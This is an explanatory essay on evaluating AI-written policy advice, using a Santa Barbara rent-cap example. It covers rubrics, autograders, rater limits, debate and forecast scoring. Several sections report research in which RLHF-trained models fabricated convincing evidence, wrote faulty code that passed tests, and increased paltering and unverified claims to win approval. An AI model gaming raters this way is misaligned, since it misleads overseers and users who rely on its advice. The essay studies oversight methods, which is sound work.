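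Even without any conflict of interest, each expert in a small group has a lot of influence. One careless judgement among 30,000 makes little difference to a model, but a mistake in a rubric affects every answer graded with it. Mercor recruited a few prominent people to help design rubrics and cases for APEX, its test of models on 200 tasks from banking, law, consulting and medicine. According to Fortune (2025), they included the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Mercor also lists Summers among its investors. APEX isn't about public policy, but a developer could easily recruit a similar group to write a policy rubric. Economists with similar careers might all give points for discussing housing supply and none for discussing what happens to a family that has to move.

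Mercor had a related problem when it hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student comedy magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that they needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place. Good advice on rents probably varies by place too.

### Making a few expert marks go further

An automatic grader is a language model that marks answers in place of a human rater. Experts write a rubric, which the developer gives to the grader with each question and answer. Experts also mark a sample of the answers, so that the developer can see how far the grader's marks differ from theirs. If the difference is small enough, the grader marks the rest.

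The expert sample can also correct the grader's average. Imagine that the grader marks 30,000 answers from 1 to 7 and gives an average of 5.2. Experts mark a random 300 of them and average 4.7, while the grader's average on the same 300 is 5.3. The grader is too generous by 0.6, so the corrected average is:

5.2 + (4.7 − 5.3) = 4.6

This can be much more precise than using the experts' marks alone. If experts' marks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average over 300 answers has a standard error of about 0.087. If the gap between the grader's mark and the experts' has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.046. Without the grader, the experts would have to mark about 1,050 answers to be that precise. But if the gap varied as much as the experts' marks do, the grader would add no precision.

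The correction fixes the average mark but not the individual marks, so it is enough for reporting how good a finished model is but not for training. In training, the model learns from the mark on each answer, and a grader that marks one kind of answer too highly will teach the model to write more of that kind.

A rubric also goes out of date. Experts who wrote one in the week after Santa Barbara's vote might have given a point for saying that the cap takes effect in January. After the petition put the cap on hold, an automatic grader would keep awarding that point until somebody changed the rubric.

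### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of using a rubric for the research organisation RAND:

| Method | What the grader does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | Reads the whole rubric and gives a mark in one step | Most accurate overall |
| Metaprompting | Uses a rubric that a language model has rewritten | Worse than the single rubric |
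| List of items | Marks each item separately, then adds up the points | No consistent advantage, but may help small models or long lists |
| Criteria decomposition | Uses a rubric that a model has split into weighted parts | Consistently worse than simpler methods |
| Prompt optimisation | Uses instructions that software has tuned on artificial examples | Worse than the single rubric |

The researchers measured error as the average distance between the grader's marks and the experts', adjusted for the length of the scale. The single rubric's error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline graders'. If the researchers adjusted by dividing by the scale's length, the difference is 0.45 to 1.25 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

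However, the baseline graders used the same single rubrics. They were small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading. So the difference of 9 to 25 points mostly shows that larger general models apply a rubric better than these baselines. The evidence for a simple rubric is the separate comparison in the table, where the more elaborate methods did worse. That result is useful for a policy rubric because splitting the criteria into ever smaller parts is an obvious approach.

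None of the four sets of answers was policy analysis. They were 235 argumentative essays by American school pupils, 48 answers about biology techniques, the records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 replies to harmful requests. The essays come closest, since a pupil has to argue for a position. But experts marked them with a rubric for a school exam, and a well-argued essay can score highly on such a rubric even if its forecast is wrong. The graders were models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may do better. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, partly because of their cost.

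The best automatic grader did about as well as a few non-experts, and sometimes better, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Three administrative assistants had marked 47 of the essays, and three research assistants had marked the biology answers. Dev and colleagues call this a small, preliminary pilot. They recommend using automatic graders in place of non-expert raters or alongside them, and they advise anyone who builds a test to check the grader against experts in the field first. That advice is sound, but the check still requires experts, so the grader only reduces the need for them.

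### Hedging and trade-offs

A grader can also have a low average error and still be useless. GPT-4o's recommendations on American foster care averaged 2.97 out of 3 for coherence, so a program that gave every text a 3 would have been off by only 0.03 points on average, but its kappa would have been zero.

Results are less encouraging for qualities that matter in policy advice. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, many of whom argued with a chatbot about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers then used language models to analyse how the chatbots had argued. On hedging and trade-offs, human and model ratings agreed only weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.215, a measure of agreement that treats small gaps between ratings as less serious than large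 ones.

Hedging and trade-offs are a large part of what the council would want a rater to judge. An answer should express as much uncertainty as the evidence on rent control warrants, and should state who loses from each option. Chen and colleagues studied conversations in which a chatbot tried to change someone's mind, so the agreement might be higher for written advice. Weak agreement also doesn't show that the model was wrong, because people may disagree about what counts as hedging. A developer can check this by having two people rate the same answers. If they agree no better than a person and the model do, the definition of hedging probably needs work before anyone replaces the model.

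This result is compatible with RAND's, because a model can apply a detailed exam rubric fairly accurately and still rate a loosely defined quality differently from people. A developer should therefore test a policy grader separately on each part of the answer, since a good overall score for the grader could come entirely from how well it grades facts and presentation.

### The grader inherits the experts' disagreement

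To check an automatic grader against experts, researchers usually compare its marks with the experts' average. Dev and colleagues did this for the essays and the biology answers. For the DNA tasks, only one of three biologists marked each record, so there is no way to tell whether they would have disagreed.

The average of several experts' marks can be a mark that no expert would defend. The two housing experts first gave the cap answer 6 and 3, so a grader that gives it 4.5 counts as perfectly accurate against their average. The grader's mark also looks more certain than the experts' marks, because a grader with fixed settings will give almost the same mark every time. A developer could mistake this consistency for a sign that the question has one right answer.

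Disagreement also limits how well any grader can appear to do. If a grader captured everything that the experts' judgements have in common and nothing else, its correlation with their average would be:

√(reliability of the average)

The three psychiatrists' average mark for correctness had an intraclass correlation of 0.434, so even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at only about 0.66 (or slightly higher, since the intraclass correlation counts constant differences in strictness as disagreement). A developer who saw 0.66 might blame the grader and keep adjusting it. The correlation might then rise, but only because the grader had begun to copy the habits of those three psychiatrists, and it would fall again if three others did the marking.

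The labels can also be worse than they look. If some experts secretly gave the answers to a chatbot, as some contractors working for OpenAI reportedly did, the developer would be comparing one model's marks with another's and might find excellent agreement. Bao and colleagues openly used models as judges. Two models drawn at random from a group of four marked each open-ended answer against a reference answer. All four were among the 11 models being tested, so each would have helped to mark about half of its own answers unless the researchers prevented it. They tested the judges' robustness, and averaging two judges' marks should dilute any favouritism. But a judge whose reference answer recommends the cap could still mark down a well-argued case for permits.

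A developer can see the disagreement by comparing the grader with each expert separately. The grader might match the first housing expert closely and the second hardly at all, which a comparison with their average would hide. The developer could then ask both experts to mark another 20 answers and explain the largest gaps. If the second expert's objections are about tenants who haven't found a home yet, the rubric needs a line about these tenants, and the council should decide how many points that line is worth.

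## Analyses that a rater cannot check

Even if both housing experts knew California law, had no stake in the outcome and had a full hour for each answer, they might still approve a bad one. The quality of an analysis depends partly on information that isn't in the text and on events that haven't happened yet.

An analysis can be too long for many careful readers to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that checking one claim in an AI-written research report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. They tested doctoral-level specialists under favourable conditions. Each specialist had published on the subject, proposed the questions the reports answered, and picked the three reports out of six that they felt most confident about. The claims they judged included hidden tests, most of which were genuine sentences that the researchers had altered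 to add an error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification. The specialists got only 60.8 percent of these tests right.

Four out of five test claims were false, so a rater who rejected every claim would have scored 80 percent. If any rejection of a false claim counted as correct, the specialists missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

A report on rent caps can also draw on dozens of sources. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main effort in checking such a report is tracing its claims to their sources rather than reading it. The reader has to work out which passage supports which sentence, what the writer ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

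Omissions, such as the missing referendum, are especially hard to catch because there is no sentence to check. Forecasts also depend on choices that the writer may not mention, such as how many years to include or whether a flat sold to its tenant counts as lost. In 2030 a rater could count the flats that landlords had withdrawn from the market, but not the ones they would have withdrawn without a cap.

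### A true figure in the wrong place

Suppose Santa Barbara has 20,000 rented homes and the cap would cover 12,000 of them (all figures in this example are invented). The permits answer cites a peer-reviewed study of another city, where landlords withdrew 15 percent of flats after the city capped rents, and concludes that Santa Barbara should expect to lose 3,000 rented homes. The cap answer is clumsier. It also predicts that landlords will withdraw some flats, but puts the number anywhere from several hundred to 2,000, depending on how easily they can sell.

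A rater with ten minutes looks up the study, finds the 15 percent figure in its summary, and confirms that 15 percent of 20,000 is 3,000. She prefers the permits answer because it seems better researched and more useful.

But the 15 percent applied only to flats that the other city's law covered. Half of the withdrawals there were also sales to people who then lived in the flats, and in this example Santa Barbara's rules would prevent such sales. The forecast shrinks accordingly:

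- All rented homes: 20,000 × 0.15 = 3,000
- Only the homes that the cap covers: 12,000 × 0.15 = 1,800
- Without sales to owner-occupiers: 1,800 × 0.5 = 900

To find this, the rater would have had to read how the study counted flats, look up which homes the cap covers, and know the city's rules on sales. Everything she did check was true, and she wasn't careless or biased. Even 900 is only a better guess, because landlords who can't sell might leave flats empty instead.

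### When approval becomes the target

One such judgement does little damage, but a pattern of them affects training. If raters often prefer answers with precise figures and firm conclusions, the reward model learns to score these features highly, and the language model learns to supply them. It can learn this without any intention to deceive.

A simple model shows why the parts that raters can't check suffer most. Suppose an answer's mark is its true quality plus an error that raters share, such as a weakness for confident prose. The two are independent and normally distributed, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest mark, as a rough stand-in for training:

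| What raters are judging | Standard deviation of their error | Winner's lead over the average mark | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts they can look up | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Forecasts they can't check | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The marks for forecasts rise twice as much as the marks for facts, although the forecasts actually improve only half as much. Quality still improves in this model because error and quality are unrelated. Quality can fall if raters penalise an honest admission of doubt.

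Early evidence suggested that raters do mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowd workers who rated the answers. The workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. By the researchers' own count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without such instructions, but the workers thought they contained more. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused the other. The researchers concede that their own error annotations, which served as the standard, were not strictly unbiased.

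In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with human feedback affects raters' judgements of its output. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They could see the passage and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

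RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

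In the first setting, people misjudged 58.5 percent of all answers after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote.

### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages in the reading task so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to give answers that sounded correct instead.

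Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings by using a newer model that could take in the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passage again, most of that gain disappeared, but the newer model still didn't earn higher rewards by becoming less accurate. The original result may therefore have depended partly on the old model. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

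*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that many developers cut long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates the conditions of real raters, who don't have time to check long articles.

The critique makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions with checkable answers, but the faulty set-up is fairly realistic for policy forecasts. No rater or reward model in 2026 can check a forecast of how many flats landlords will have withdrawn by 2030, so a model can get a high score only by making the forecast look right. The repaired experiment suggests that training on ratings is safer when the model and the reward model both have the evidence, since the model became more accurate under those conditions.

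*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the evaluator's top mark. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8 percent, empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent, unverified claims by 4.2 percent and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1 percent. Contested political questions might justify some of the vaguer wording, but not the increase in unverified claims.

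*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially when researchers rewarded models only for changing people's beliefs. The researchers improved both honesty and persuasiveness by starting from a stronger model, guiding its choice of strategy and basing the reward partly on how it persuaded people. A reward for changing beliefs differs from a reward for high ratings, but a model can earn either without being right.

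### Why persuasiveness is not quality

Current models are very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

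The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims per conversation explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims they heard had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

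The debaters had picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI had to defend the same ones, so its success is no evidence that those positions were right. Chen and colleagues' second experiment shows this even more clearly. Chatbots argued against whatever each participant already believed, and they moved people toward opposite conclusions about the minimum wage, which can't both be right.

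A rater comparing two written answers is in a better position than someone chatting with a single persuader, because each answer may reveal what the other leaves out. But if an answer makes 37 claims, roughly the AI's average per conversation in Hackenburg's study, she has more reasons to agree than she can check in ten minutes.

### Can experts predict policy effects?

Experts cannot be relied on to recognise a good forecast without checking its sources. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better on average than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that projected past trends. Events that they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the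 time. Specialists were no more accurate on their own subjects than experts from other fields.

Most of Tetlock's questions were about events such as elections and wars, rather than the effects of a policy. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope came closer to testing forecasts of policy effects in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They asked 208 academics how 15 treatments, such as different payments, would affect the effort that online workers put into a typing task. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, field and citations did not predict who forecast well, and non-experts ranked the treatments about as well as the academics did.

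These findings support averaging several independent forecasts instead of trusting the most distinguished expert, but they don't show that an average would work as well for rent caps. The typing task was short and its results came quickly, whereas landlords respond to a cap over years, while also responding to interest rates and court rulings.

### What each remedy can reach

Developers could improve on a quick preference judgement in several ways, but none of them covers all five parts of a policy answer:

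| Remedy | Facts | Predicted effects | Value weights | Feasibility | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking separate claims | Yes | Only the evidence cited | No | Claims about current law | No |
| More time, sources and AI critiques | Yes | Faulty reasoning and some omissions | Can reveal hidden weights | Yes | Can reveal overconfidence |
| Debate between models | Disputed facts | Weaknesses that an opponent finds | Can reveal them, but not settle them | Obstacles that an opponent raises | No |
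| Scoring forecasts later | No | Yes, for the policy adopted | No | Whether the plan went ahead | No |
| Comparison with completed trials | No | Yes, for policies that someone has tested | No | Sometimes | No |

### Checking claims one at a time

A developer can split an answer into separate claims and have a suitable expert check each one. Software can do some of this work. Huang and colleagues built a checking system that was 27.5 percentage points more accurate on their benchmark than SAFE, an older system. But they had also used their systems to propose corrections to the benchmark's labels, and those corrections might favour their approach. For claims about policy reports, the baseline models that Abdurahaman and colleagues tested were right only about half the time.

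The bigger limit is that an argument can be wrong even if each of its stated claims is true. A checker of the permits answer would get these claims:

1. The study exists.
2. Landlords in the other city withdrew 15 percent of flats.
3. Santa Barbara has 20,000 rented homes.
4. Fifteen percent of 20,000 is 3,000.

A checker who relied on the study's summary would pass all four. The error is in the answer's unstated assumption that the 15 percent applies to every rented home. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long AI-written reports, addresses part of this problem by tracing uncited claims back to sources given earlier in the report, but it excludes several types of claim that nobody can verify from outside sources. Developers could ask models to list their assumptions as claims, but a model that had misread the study would probably leave out the crucial one.

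### More time, better sources and AI critics

People with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen's reading task, while the raters had three minutes. Giving policy raters more time would help, but an expert's hour is expensive, and the specialists in *DeepFact* struggled even in their own subjects.

Whenever an AI system disagreed with a specialist's verdict, it had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 to 90.9 percent. Part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again. The method also can't correct an error that both the specialist and the AI miss, since only disagreements lead to a review.

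A rater's accuracy can depend on what she sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a test of several kinds of AI help for fact-checkers, on cases where the AI was not very confident. Some kinds made people rely on the AI too much, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Showing only search results and a list of evidence raised accuracy from 61.5 to 79.3 percent when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. For the permits answer, showing the rater the passage about which flats the study counted would therefore be better than telling her that the forecast is too high.

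Repeated checks help only if they can fail in different ways. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are 30 and 10 percent. A false claim then survives one check at most 40 percent of the time (30 + 10), and three independent checks at most 0.4³ = 6.4 percent of the time. But if three people look up the same summary, their checks are not independent, because they will all find the same figure, even if it is wrong.

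### Setting two models against each other

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's mistakes. A model defending the cap would have an incentive to point out that the study counted only covered flats, so the rater wouldn't have to discover this herself.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate between AI models helps people judge COVID-19 claims with known answers. Of the 68 participants, half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of discussion, either with two GPT-4o debaters or with a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Only the models received the sources.

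Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 60.0 percent after a start of 61.4. Among people who had started with the right answer, an adviser arguing for the wrong one talked about half out of it. Debate helped people with mainstream and sceptical views by about the same amount. (The larger gain of 15.2 points that the paper reports for the mainstream group is the gap between debate and the single adviser, not an improvement on where the group began.)

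The comparison is hard on the single adviser. From the paper's breakdown, people ended up right about 84 percent of the time when the adviser was right, and 37 percent when it was wrong. If its advice is right a share q of the time, their accuracy is:

0.37 + 0.47q

When q is about 70 percent, this matches the 70 percent that debate achieved. So if these rates held, a single adviser that was right more than 70 percent of the time would be more useful than a debate. A model may well be right that often on factual questions, but nobody knows how often its forecasts about rent caps are right.

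Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but with language models as judges, so that result doesn't show whether debate helps people. In a newer study of human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The study describes the benefit as extending to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. But the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so this is no real evidence of an effect. The two pairs of percentages match samples of 92 and 89 judgements respectively, which would be small.

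Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a person may be unable to follow a long debate, or to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie. It proposes that models work together to resolve their disagreements instead of competing. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the gap widened.

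Rahman's claims were either true or false, unlike "Santa Barbara should cap rents". A debate could show that one answer ignores people still looking for a home, but the judge's verdict on the whole question would combine evidence with her own values. A debate over whether the cap will remove more than 1,000 flats within five years would be more informative.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

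Forecasts don't need raters if the developer can wait. The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An answer that gave a 70 percent chance of a petition putting Santa Barbara's cap on hold would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one that gave 10 percent would have scored 0.81. An answer of 50 percent always scores 0.25. By the same measure, the confidence of Rahman's judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to the single adviser, so after the adviser they would have scored better by saying 50 percent every time.

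A single forecast is weak evidence of which model is better. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70 percent of the time, and one model always says 70 percent while another always says 50. The first model's average advantage in Brier score is only 0.04 per forecast, and that advantage varies by chance from one event to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The expected advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 84 independent forecasts. A developer could collect that many across several cities, but one council's decision on rents would supply only a handful.

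This method also works only for forecasts precise enough to score. "Landlords may withdraw some flats" is too vague, so a developer has to ask for a number, a date and a probability. If the city adopts the cap, nobody will learn whether the permits answer correctly predicted what would have happened without it. By the time the five-year results are in, the developer will have replaced the model several times.

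### Comparing advice with completed trials

A developer can avoid the wait by using policies that governments have already tested. The model receives a description of a randomised trial without the results and forecasts the policy's effect. Because the trial had a comparison group, its results also show roughly what would have happened without the policy.

Government trials can find much smaller effects than published research. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compiled 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as rewording a letter about a public service. The trials covered 23 million people, and the changes increased participation by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average for nudges in academic journals was 8.7 points. An adviser who relied on the journals would have promised about six times as much as these teams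 achieved, although part of the gap arises because the teams tested different changes from those in the journals. A model that copies published effects into its advice would make a similar mistake, and a rater who checked its citations would find them accurate.

Trials of this kind are most common for cheap changes that an agency can make for some people and not others, such as rewording a letter. A city can't easily cap rents for a random half of its landlords without affecting the other half. A trial's results may also be in the model's training data, so developers need trials that finished after the model was trained. For rent caps, the nearest substitutes are the comparisons of cities and buildings in Kholodilin's review, but a model trained on the review can repeat its findings without being able to predict what would happen in Santa Barbara.
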